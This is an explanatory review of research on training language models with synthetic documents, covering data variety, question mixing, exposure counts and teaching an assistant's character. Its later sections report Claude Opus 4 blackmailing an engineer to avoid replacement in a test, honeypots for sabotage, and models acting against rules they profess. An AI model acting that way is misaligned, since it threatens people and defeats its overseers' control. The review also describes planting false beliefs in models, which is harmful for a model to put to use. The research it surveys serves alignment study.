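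In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) had four models rewrite the same web text. The choice of generator mattered little: models trained on the results scored between 48.9% and 49.9% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 45.5% without rewritten text. Varying the kind of rewriting made more difference. The researchers also trained models with one billion weights on a trillion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. These models scored 52.5% when the synthetic part was only questions and answers, and 57.4% when it was BeyondWeb, the researchers' mixture of formats, styles and reorganized texts. The gain from questions and answers leveled off during training, while the gain from BeyondWeb kept growing.

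BeyondWeb also started from better web pages, so variety does not explain all of the difference. In a smaller test by the same team, better source pages added only 0.6 points, which suggests that variety still explains much of it. The team works for DatologyAI, which sells this kind of data preparation.

### When varied documents contradict one another

A model has the most freedom to vary a text when it writes a new document that is only related to the old one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, searched a model's pretraining text for pairs of similar documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They trained the model to write one member of a pair from the other, then had it write 75 billion tokens from 10 billion tokens of real text. Compared with repeating the 10 billion tokens, pretraining on both the real and the new text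 gave 42% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. With five times as much real text to start from, the figure was 48%.

One of the real documents is a review of San Diego coffeehouses. The reviewer complains that Café Lestat buys good beans but does not know how to make excellent espresso. A document generated from this review calls Café Lestat the best in the city and its baristas "amazing". This may do no harm in pretraining, where the aim is a better general model, but a model meant to learn about Café Lestat from the generated document would learn the opposite of the reviewer's opinion.

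Such errors were common. A fact-checking procedure found verifiable errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger, compared with 1.8% of real ones. About a quarter of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 7.8% in the larger were about a different subject from their source. The generator had only 3 billion weights and no instructions, so a current model would do better. EntiGraph, which puts the source text in every prompt, stayed closer to that text. In a manual check of 150 sentences, about half were subjective and the rest were almost always factual.

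Slocum and colleagues found that consistency with the universe context strongly affects belief, so contradictions are a serious problem in documents meant to instill one claim. Variety makes contradictions more likely, even when the generator has the context in its prompt. A description of Wren may not cover a mistake that made no difference to the customer, or one that Wren discovers a week later. These cases won't come up in ten documents about wrong departure times, but they will in 10,000 varied ones, and the generator will have to decide them afresh each time. It might have Wren write to the customer about last week's harmless error in one document and let a similar error pass in the next.

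The developer can settle such cases in the universe context before generating the full set of documents. Reading trial documents shows which cases are missing, and Apollo Research recommends starting with about five and revising the context until they come out right. It also suggests having a model check the full set against any firm requirements. For Wren, the model would check that the assistant admits its mistake in every document and ignore the customer's name, the trade and the genre, which should vary.

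## Mixing and ordering documents, questions and demonstrations

A developer can also leave the documents unchanged and train the model on other material alongside them, such as questions with answers or conversations that show the behavior. With one biography per person, Allen-Zhu and Li's small model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when its question training came after the biographies. It answered 86.6% correctly when they mixed the same training questions in with the biographies from the start.

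### Questions mixed in from the start

The mixed training set held the biographies of 100,000 people and six questions about each of 50,000 of them. A program drew the entries at random, without placing a person's questions next to their biography. About eight in ten entries were questions. With the more natural biographies written by LLaMA-1, the model correctly answered 77.7% of the questions about the other 50,000 people.

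During training, the model first learned to answer the training questions, and soon afterwards it could predict the facts in those people's biographies. It took longer to predict the facts in the biographies of the other half of the people, and it began to answer questions about them only after that. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies to pass the test, starting from past exam questions. In their account, the model stores facts from the questions and then learns how a biography corresponds to what it has stored. Training on a larger share of questions raised accuracy on the other half, which fits this account.

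A question identifies the person only by name, so the model can lower its loss on the answer only by storing the employer under the name. When trained on biographies alone, it can also predict the employer from the birthday and home town. The benefit of questions presumably carries over to people without them because, by the time the model learns those people's biographies, it already looks for an employer under a name and can store the new ones the same way. Rewording and shuffling the biographies made little difference in mixed training, as one would expect if the questions had already tied the facts to the names.

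Ordinary pretraining data has a very different mixture. Only 2% of Llama's pretraining tokens came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers recommend putting more such text into pretraining instead of saving it all for finetuning.

### Practice questions before new documents

The mixed run doesn't show whether the questions have to come early or only have to be present. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2, which had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. They collected the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 and had a language model write roughly five questions for each. Llama-2 could train on 1,720 articles with their questions. It then had to learn 256 new articles without seeing any questions about them.

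The researchers suspected that documents are harder to learn from than questions. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* contains the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", which does not name the film. A model that has practiced on questions such as "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" may store such a sentence in a form that helps it answer such questions. The table shows the percentage of questions about the new articles that were answered exactly.

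| Training, in order | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then new articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions, then practice articles, then new articles | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Practice questions and articles together, then new articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
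| None, with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Training on all the documents before the questions, the usual order, gained only a few points over training on the documents alone. Practicing in separate stages was not much better for the smaller model, partly because it forgot the practice questions while it trained on the practice articles, and its accuracy on those questions fell from almost perfect to 30%. Training on practice questions and articles together prevented this. The best schedule for the smaller model began with the questions alone, continued with questions and articles together, and ended with the new articles. It scored 48.1%.

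Jiang and colleagues also varied the order within the practice stage, in which the model trained on every question and article three times. When all three copies of the questions came before all three copies of their article, the smaller model scored 38.2%, compared with 27.2% for the reverse. When they cycled through the whole set three times, it scored 45.9% with questions first and 43.2% with articles first. The gap is probably smaller here because the questions from one pass come before the articles of the next, whichever starts the cycle.

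Part of what the model learns from practice carries over to other subjects. After practicing on articles about other subjects, the smaller model scored 36.9% on the films, compared with 23.6% for the usual order. On Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, the same kind of practice raised its score from 29.6% to 58.1%. Keeping the new articles in the training data during the question stage did not change the score for the usual order, so forgetting does not explain why that order does worse.

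The equivalent for Wren would be to train the model first on profiles of Heron and a few dozen other assistants, with conversations that show how each assistant's replies reflect its profile, and then on Wren's documents. Barracuda's demonstrations helped the seven invented chatbots in roughly this way.

### Questions about the new text itself

A developer can also write questions about the new text. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, did this for 128 Japanese news articles about culture and entertainment, all of them newer than the training data of their model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They repeated a cycle of three stages:

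1. The model trains on 200 paraphrases of each article.
2. It trains on 50 questions with answers about each article.
3. It answers those questions itself, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the reference answer to its own.

DPO works on pairs of answers to the same question q. Here the good answer g comes from the article and the other answer, m, is the model's own. The loss is

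L = −log σ( (1/β) · [ log( p(g | q) / p_ref(g | q) ) − log( p(m | q) / p_ref(m | q) ) ] )

p_ref is the model as it stood after the second stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls when g becomes more likely than it was, relative to m. Yamamoto and Kawahara use this to push out wrong answers that the model gives from older knowledge.

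The model answered 2% of the questions correctly before training, 54% after one cycle and at best 68% over seven cycles. Training on questions and answers alone never got beyond 26%. The best score was 32% without the paraphrases, 30% without the second stage and 46% without DPO. Cutting the questions to a tenth lowered the best score more (to 49%) than cutting the paraphrases to a tenth (to 63%). With 500 questions per article, the score reached 82% in the second cycle. Each figure is based on 100 sampled questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

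These numbers are not comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, because Yamamoto and Kawahara ended each cycle with a test of new questions about the same articles. The articles are at most about 500 characters long, and with 500 training questions on each, many test questions must closely resemble one the model has already practiced. *PASTA* is good evidence that training on questions about a text teaches a model the facts in it. It is weaker evidence on whether a model can answer questions about text it has only read, which the film and biography experiments measured. The order of training is also less unusual than it looks, since from the second cycle onward the paraphrases come after a round of questions.

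### Documents or conversations

Questions with answers are already short conversations, so a developer might be able to drop the documents and write only conversations. Slocum and colleagues tried this with their false claims. They had a language model list situations in which an assistant's reply could support a claim, turn them into ideas for conversations, and write the conversations. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on cake temperatures, and the assistant recommends 450 °F and explains why.

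Conversations planted the claims less well than documents when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, as is usual, but equally well when it also covered the user's messages. The same researchers used conversations to plant claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, because OpenAI's finetuning service does not accept plain documents, and these models took up the claims strongly.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, seem to contradict this. They work at Anthropic and wanted to teach Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. They took several collections of documents about it, some phrased as what Anthropic wants from Claude and others as what Claude tends to do or prefers. For each document, Claude wrote a user's question that a lightly reworded version of the document would answer. They then trained separate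 models on the documents and on these conversations.

The documents did better in every style on tests of factual recall and made-up answers, but were only slightly ahead on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model picks up most of its knowledge from documents during pretraining, and learns from conversations mainly how to use it. A model trained on replies full of unfamiliar information might learn the information, or it might learn that the assistant makes things up on that subject.

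Kutasov and colleagues present their result as agreeing with that of Slocum and colleagues, but the two agree only for conversations in which the loss skips the user's messages. If Kutasov and colleagues followed the usual practice of skipping them, there is no conflict. Even if they trained on both sides, the user's messages were short questions written to fit a finished document, so they would have added little. The tests also differ. Slocum and colleagues measured whether a model sided with the false claim or the true one, which is closer to answering open-ended questions than to recalling a long text. On the open-ended questions, Kutasov and colleagues found only a small gap between documents and conversations. So conversations can replace documents for a single claim, but a long description with many details seems to be learned better from documents.

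Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* supports the same conclusion. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's character, on conversations in which it shows that character, or on both. They tested recall with requests such as "List five important principles for how LLMs should interact with humans" and scored how well each point in the answer matched the intended traits. The documents raised this score much more than the conversations did.

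### Documents first, demonstrations second

However, the early document-trained versions of Gemini could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. In the final results, demonstrations improved behavior on all four safety tests, and documents improved it on most of them, often adding to the gains from demonstrations. The tests differed a good deal from the training data. In one, Gemini played a therapist and another model played a client who tried to get it to endorse a delusion.

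Documents can also determine what a model learns from the demonstrations that follow. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained on identical demonstrations can come to hold different values if they were first trained on different documents. "Midtraining" means training on such documents after pretraining and before the demonstration conversations.

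In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave a model the invented job of choosing which of five ships to send on a trade route. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. They then tested it on cases where the two favored different ships.

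| Documents | Demonstrations | Choices that match the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favor profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favor the charter | 46% |

Training on the documents almost completely determined how the model handled the ambiguous case, and 164 contrary demonstrations reversed most of that effect. In conversation, the two charter models were equally accurate about the rules and about equally likely to say that they preferred rules to profit, so a developer who only asked them about the charter would have missed the change.

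Gaps in the demonstrations caused problems even when no demonstration contradicted the charter. In another run, the demonstrations covered five of the charter's rules, and the other two appeared only in documents. GLM followed those two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% after training on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents included examples of dispatchers applying the two rules. Replacing these examples with descriptions of the same length shrank the gain in both models. This is a problem for purely declarative text, because documents are meant to cover situations that nobody can demonstrate.

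The effect of the documents also depends on the kind of training that follows. On a Gemma 4 model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary demonstrations, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the model could reason before choosing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and picked the profitable ship anyway. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar loss of effect. Documents about misaligned AI made a model's behavior worse on tests close to the documents, but this tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI.

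Baines and colleagues caution that their pipeline may not match what AI companies do, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the effect of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The invented shipping job is also an odd setting for training a habit. Still, 2% is a small amount of contamination. A set of demonstrations for Wren could easily include a few dozen transcripts in which the assistant doesn't mention its own error, and the developer should probably look for these before writing more documents.

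### Knowing a claim without bringing it up

In the charter runs, the model mentioned the rule but overrode it. Often a model can state a claim when asked but never brings it up in a task where it matters. Saliency is how readily a model brings up something it has learned, and the right amount depends on the purpose.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents containing planted claims, one of which was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. Models trained on the plain documents brought up the planted subject far more often than before, even when a question was only distantly related, such as what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Many of the documents mention the claim near the beginning, so a general bias toward the subject lowers the training loss.

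They reduced these stray mentions with the tag and web text that they also used for the cake claim. Every document had the same tag, which they left out of the loss. The model therefore learns that text after the tag tends to be about Relyvrio, but it never learns to write the tag, and ordinary conversations don't contain it. They also mixed in one page of web text for each generated document, so mentioning Relyvrio everywhere would raise the loss. Together, the tag and web text greatly reduced stray mentions and barely affected belief in the claim, although the final models still brought it up somewhat more than the original model did. Leaving out the web text increased the mentions again. Including the tag in the loss weakened belief, particularly on questions about consequences. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced the mentions, but it weakened belief.

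When the researchers told a model that its recent finetuning had contained something false and asked what it was, the model sometimes named the planted subject. It did so about as often when they said the information was true, so its answers showed only how prominent the subject had become, not that the model knew the information was false.

The team that trained gpt-oss models had the opposite problem, since its models often recalled a claim but did not use it in a test. The team wrote documents closer to the test. It also dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text, to make the claim available in any context. Placing the test's own prompts in front of the training documents improved recall most. But it made some models' replies read like web pages and badly damaged those models' ability to chat, so the team largely stopped doing it.

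A false claim about a drug should stay out of unrelated conversations, but Wren's trait has to work even when nobody mentions mistakes, so a tag that limits the trait to document-like text could do harm. Keeping ordinary web text in the training mix seems safer, because a developer does not want Wren to talk about mistakes when it has made none. Both suggestions extend results on facts to a trait.

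### What the model loses

Training on documents can damage a model's ability to hold a conversation. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama-2 stopped following the question-and-answer format after several passes over raw documents, so they added 64 question-answer pairs to the document-training stage. The gpt-oss team saw replies that began normally but ran on into random words or web-style text instead of stopping. This affected 2% to 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b and almost none from another open model, Kimi K2.5. Adding the end-of-reply marker to the training documents did not fix the problem.

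General ability can suffer as well. Over seven cycles of *PASTA*, the model's score on a Japanese conversation test fell from 4.42 to 3.81. Yamamoto and Kawahara call the loss minimal, but it is large for training on 128 short articles. Google DeepMind spent weeks working with documents that severely reduced ability. The team thinks starting from a pretrained model helped, because a model that has already learned to chat can lose that skill. Mixing ordinary chat data into the demonstrations also helped a lot.

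The demonstrations also had side effects. Google DeepMind's demonstrations contained no calls to software tools, and Gemini sometimes became worse at using them. It might then invent a reason for not using a tool, which can look like a principled refusal in a safety test. In another set, meant to teach "appropriate agency", the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but Gemini learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

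According to the team, a model trained on too many examples of the form "if X, then Y" can lower its loss by learning "always Y". If Wren makes and admits a mistake in every conversation, the model may learn to always admit a mistake, even when its answer was right. The remedy is to include many conversations in which Wren gets things right and says nothing about errors.

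## How many exposures models of different sizes need

The experiments so far used models ranging from under half a billion to 175 billion weights, and a number of exposures that suits one size may be too few or more than necessary for another. Size may also matter more for reciting a text than for answering a reworded question about it or acting on it, so the number of exposures needed has to be measured separately for each.

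### Reciting after 64, 32 and 16 exposures

The most direct counts come from research on copyright. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) studied when models begin to reproduce books from their training data. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights from scratch on 83 billion tokens each. About 98% of the tokens were educational web text, and the rest were excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long, the most the models could process at once.

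The researchers put some of the excerpts into groups of 500 and controlled how often each group appeared, from once to 128 times, so a single training run tested every level of repetition. After training, they gave the model the opening of an excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the book's text. The score is the length of the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the length of the true text. Two unrelated passages score about 0.18.

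| Exposures | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Xu and colleagues found that substantial recitation began at about 64 exposures for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 16 for the largest. No model reproduced even 50 tokens exactly from an excerpt it had seen fewer than eight times. After 128 exposures, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens without an error from 248 of the 500 excerpts when given the 50 tokens that came before.

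They extrapolate that a model with 70 billion weights might memorize a passage after only two or three exposures, but they did not train one. Their three figures fit the formula

exposures ≈ 64 · M^(−2/3)

where M is the number of weights in billions. This gives 64, 31 and 16 for the models they trained, and about 4 for 70 billion weights. Neither estimate is firm. The exposure counts they tested double from one to the next, so each threshold could be off by almost a factor of two, and 70 billion is nearly nine times the size of their largest model. Developers also usually train a 70-billion-weight model on far more text, which gives it more time to forget.

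According to Xu and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models memorize more, and in 2023 that the chance of memorizing a sequence rises roughly with the logarithm of how often it appears in the training data. Most of this research aimed to prevent memorization, for example by removing duplicates.

A model can also learn a lot about a passage without being able to recite it. In one variant, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with randomly chosen text from other books. The largest model's score on the part they kept stayed at 0.18 even after 128 exposures. But its perplexity on the true continuation fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so it had become much better at predicting the repeated text.

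When trained with goldfish loss, which leaves a small share of the tokens (here 2%) out of the loss, the largest model scored below 0.4 after 128 exposures, while the ordinary version scored above 0.95 on most excerpts. The two did about equally well on general ability tests. The thresholds of 64, 32 and 16 exposures therefore mark when a model can reproduce a text, which may be earlier or later than when it has learned the content.

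### Answering questions about rare and common facts

Most of the evidence on reworded questions comes from facts in ordinary pretraining data, where researchers can count the documents that contain an answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) did this for nanochat, a small open model, and found that it was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were common in its pretraining data as on those whose answers were rare. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo's chance of recalling a fact rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, so going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

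A fact that appears in a thousand web documents usually appears in many wordings and genres, so these counts mostly measure varied exposures and cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of variety.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion weights for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system then checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details. The quality of the answers, from 0 to 1, followed

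quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights, and S is the number of publications on the topic, a proxy for how much text on it the training data contains. σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula explains 60% of the variation across all 16 models, and 74% to 94% within a single family such as Llama.

In the middle of the range, Llama models scored about 0.22 higher with ten times as many weights, but only about 0.08 higher on topics with ten times as many publications. Taken literally, these figures mean that a tenfold increase in size would make up for some 600 times fewer publications. They don't show how many exposures a larger model would save, though, because topics with more publications also have more references to remember.

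Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by interference. A network stores more facts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap. It recalls a fact when the fact's signal, which grows with its frequency f, exceeds the noise from the others:

f^b > 1/√N

N is the number of dimensions available for facts, and b sets how quickly the signal grows. If b is 1 and N grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model eight times as large needs about 2.8 (√8) times fewer exposures. If N instead grows in proportion to the width of the network, which by one estimate grows as roughly the 0.4th power of the number of weights, the larger model needs only about 1.5 times fewer. The data do not determine these exponents. In the Gutenberg experiment, the same increase in size reduced the number of exposures needed for recitation by a factor of four.

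*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also found a threshold in how often the two terms of a fact, such as a company and its chief executive, occur together in the pretraining data. Above it, a model represented the relation between the terms in a nearly linear form. The threshold was far lower for two models with 6 and 7 billion weights than for one with 1 billion, though the paper notes that three models are too few for a conclusion.

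*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) warns against counting exposures only up to a model's first correct answer, because the model can answer wrongly after more training. It can also guess an answer from related facts.

### When a model has room but does not learn

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in later work that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, so a model with a billion weights could hold about 250 megabytes. A description of Wren would take up very little of that, but whether the model stores it also depends on how much doing so reduces the loss.

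In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on the mixture. Each time a biography came up, a program shuffled its sentences and chose one of five templates for each, so the wording already varied between exposures. For a given share of biographies in the data, models below a critical size recalled almost nothing. Above that size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%. The critical size was lower when biographies made up a larger share of the data.

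More exposures did not help when biographies made up less than a threshold share of the training data. When they made up 20%, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million weights also failed after about 200 exposures to each person in a larger set of 1.28 million people. The researchers found similar thresholds in models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

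They compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for the space it uses. Suppose that one more unit of capacity lowers the loss on biographies by g, and that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A · M^(−a). With biographies making up a share r of the data, storing them pays only if

r · g > (1 − r) · a · A · M^(−a−1)

The right-hand side is the gain from using the same unit of capacity on web text. It shrinks as M grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in that text. A larger model will therefore start learning the biographies when they make up a smaller share of the data.

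Gu and colleagues raised g by training on a random subset of the biographies or by adding more compact rewordings, so that each fact appeared more often. Both methods helped the models memorize many more biographies. A profile of Wren has far fewer facts than 320,000 biographies, so g should be large enough to pass the threshold easily. A long description with hundreds of details is more likely to fall below it, if the description makes up a small share of a small model's training data.

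### Acting on a description

In the chatbot experiments, larger GPT-3 models were better at acting on the descriptions. Meinke and Evans found a much weaker trend with model size when descriptions and demonstrations conflicted.

They finetuned models on 300 short profiles of teachers. In some runs, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women, and in others the proportions were reversed. For a few countries missing from the profiles, they added 200 phrasings of a statement that contradicted the pattern, such as that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. Then they prompted the model with "Teacher from Italy:" and measured

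effect = log(odds of a woman, with the descriptions) − log(odds of a woman, without them)

The sign is reversed where the description says the teachers are men. The table's last column shows how far each effect would move a probability of 20%. For a model that had fully learned the descriptions, the probability would be about 90%.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Effect | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
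| GPT-3 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama-2 | 7 | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama-2 | 13 | 0.99 | 40% |

Making GPT-3 more than 400 times larger added only 0.21 to the effect. The smaller Llama-2 model responded more strongly than the larger one and far more strongly than the largest GPT-3, so the model family, or the way the researchers finetuned it, mattered more than size. Size seemed to help more when the prompt named a capital city instead of the country, perhaps because the model had to make an extra connection. With those prompts, the effect was 0.08 for the smallest GPT-3 and 0.31 for the largest. Every model received the same 200 phrasings, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger model would have needed fewer.

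In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained models on indirect evidence instead of descriptions. In one task, they finetuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, about its distance and direction from known cities. Paris, for example, was called "City 50337". No single statement identified it, but together they implied which city it was. When asked which city a code name referred to, GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a food commonly eaten in the city.

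GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so it must have been better at using what it had learned. But the two models may differ in design and in OpenAI's finetuning method as well as in size, and the researchers call for more careful experiments. They also compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights on a task about hidden values of variables. The smaller model was better at stating a value when asked, while the larger was better at using it in some other pieces of code.

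The two studies are compatible, since GPT-4 clearly improved on GPT-3.5, but neither study found consistent improvement with size within a family of models whose sizes are known. A more recent comparison by Imran and colleagues also favored the larger model, GPT-4o, over GPT-4o mini. Other recent work shows how far large models can generalize but doesn't compare sizes. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several examples, including a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved as if it came from that century in other contexts too.

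Sometimes even a larger model needs a minimum number of exposures because each one carries little information. In another task by Treutlein and colleagues, models saw single flips of a coin that landed on one side either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these two cases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips for any learner. Learning from demonstrations how often Wren admits a mistake also takes a minimum number of examples, whereas a description can state the frequency in one sentence.

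### Whether large models still need varied text

Larger models need fewer exposures to recite a text and probably fewer to answer questions about it. The evidence that they can learn without variety is weaker. Repeating one text did not work for the largest GPT-3 in the chatbot experiments or for a larger model trained from scratch on biographies, and the advantage of new explanations over paraphrases grew with model size.

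Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that when documents about invented events made up 5% of each batch, larger models fitted them faster and then answered more multiple-choice questions about them correctly. But in the same set of experiments, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 still learned the least from the fact lists, although it had memorized most of them.

The strongest evidence against the need for variety is that Llama 2 could answer questions about people after training on one biography of each, once it had practiced on questions about other people. A model already trained on a lot of text may need little rewording to learn simple facts, provided that it also practices answering questions. There is no comparable evidence for learning to act on a trait.

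Xu and colleagues expect a model the size of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, to memorize a passage after two or three exposures. But when Llama 3.3 was trained on planted false claims, it usually began to treat a claim as true only after 2,000 or more different documents. The two figures come from different kinds of training, and some of the claims contradicted what the model had already learned. Still, the gap between them suggests that a developer should not cut Wren's documents to a handful just because the model is large.

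Testing the documents on a small model first would save money, but Gu and colleagues warn that results from small models may be a poor guide to how larger ones will do. A mixture that teaches a small model nothing about Wren might work well in a large one.

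## Claude's constitution taught through documents and stories

Claude's constitution is longer than Wren's profile, which would fit on a page, and it also covers how the model should choose between conflicting goals. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) described the version released that January as a move from a simple list toward teaching the model how to think. In May, Kutasov and colleagues reported the results of training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Of the experiments with documents, this one comes closest to testing whether a long description of an assistant's character changes what the assistant does.

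### The blackmail test

Fortune (2025) described the best-known test, in which Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. Emails there revealed that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus often threatened to expose the affair, and its blackmail rate reached 96% in the worst case. Two other tests give the model an opportunity to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because the model stands to gain something by misbehaving. The constitution does not directly mention any of these scenarios, so a model trained on it has to work out what the constitution implies about them.

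Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no software tools for the model to operate. They think that when it was put in charge of an email account, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where many of the AIs are science-fiction villains. It then treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story. This explanation fits well with the finding that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high for Claude.

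The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller Haiku 4.5, and their base models, all pretrained before Anthropic published the tests. A base model was first trained on documents or stories through SDF, then on a small set of chat transcripts about many subjects, which taught it to hold a conversation. The comparison model was trained only on the transcripts.

### Fourteen million tokens of fiction

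For the first set of stories, the researchers gave a base model the constitution, a note that Anthropic had asked Claude for fiction about superintelligent AI, and then a length and a title, and the base model wrote the story. None of the prompts asked for blackmail or anything like the other tests. After training on 14 million tokens of these stories, the model misbehaved significantly less often on the honeypots.

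That is less text than Slocum and colleagues used to teach a single false claim about cakes, and the stories did not have to teach the model any facts about Claude. They probably worked by changing how the model predicts an AI character will behave. But the comparison model read no extra text, so this experiment alone cannot show that the AIs in the stories had to be good.

### How to phrase a document about Claude

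The researchers also wrote documents about the constitution itself and tried framing them in several ways. The table lists these framings with invented equivalents for Wren.

| Framing | Equivalent for Wren |
|---|---|
| Anthropic wants Claude to be like X | "Wren's developers want it to admit its mistakes." |
| Claude tends to be like X | "In practice, Wren admits its mistakes." |
| Claude has a preference to do X | "Wren prefers to admit its mistakes." |
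| AIs in general act as the constitution describes | "AI assistants admit their mistakes." |
| AIs that follow one part of the constitution follow the others | "Assistants that admit mistakes also say when they are unsure." |
| Imitation of ordinary web text | A podcast in which two shop owners discuss a correction they got from Wren |
| Open-ended discussion | A student's report on Wren's profile, like one on a country's constitution |

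The last two worked best. Documents that imitated web text most improved both the model's answers to questions about the constitution and its behavior on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from a discussion that explores the constitution than from a text that lays down rules, and that varying the formats also helps. This agrees with the results for court opinions and medical reports, where new explanations worked better than paraphrases.

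The instructions to the generator allow writers in the documents to criticize the constitution or be indifferent to it, and allow some documents to wander off the subject. Any quotation from Claude, however, has to conform to the constitution, since the model might otherwise learn that it behaves in ways that violate it. Google DeepMind found a subtler problem in its documents about Gemini, in which characters repeatedly criticized Gemini for some action and then realized that it had been right. The team thought this sent a muddled signal and told the generator to avoid it. The team also had the generator decide beforehand which trait a document would show, through what action, and how the reader would learn the reason.

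Anthropic's final mixture of documents, including some stories, contained more than 300 million tokens. It lowered the model's blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The best published result, before any reinforcement learning, is a drop from 65% to 19%, using a large set of documents with more emphasis on positive stories.

Three hundred million tokens is 15 times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for each of their false claims. But a constitution probably makes more than 15 claims, so the number of tokens per claim may be no larger. The relation between dataset size and behavior is also a little uncertain, because the smaller datasets were not random samples of the larger ones and contained somewhat different mixtures of documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect this to have had a noticeable effect.

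### Twelve thousand stories about keeping calm

A second set of stories showed an AI with good "mental health", because Kutasov and colleagues reasoned that a model's idea of a character comes largely from human psychology. The AI sets boundaries, copes with its own self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. The narration explains each action by describing the AI's thoughts and feelings. Many of the stories are about minor events, such as an awkward exchange with a user.

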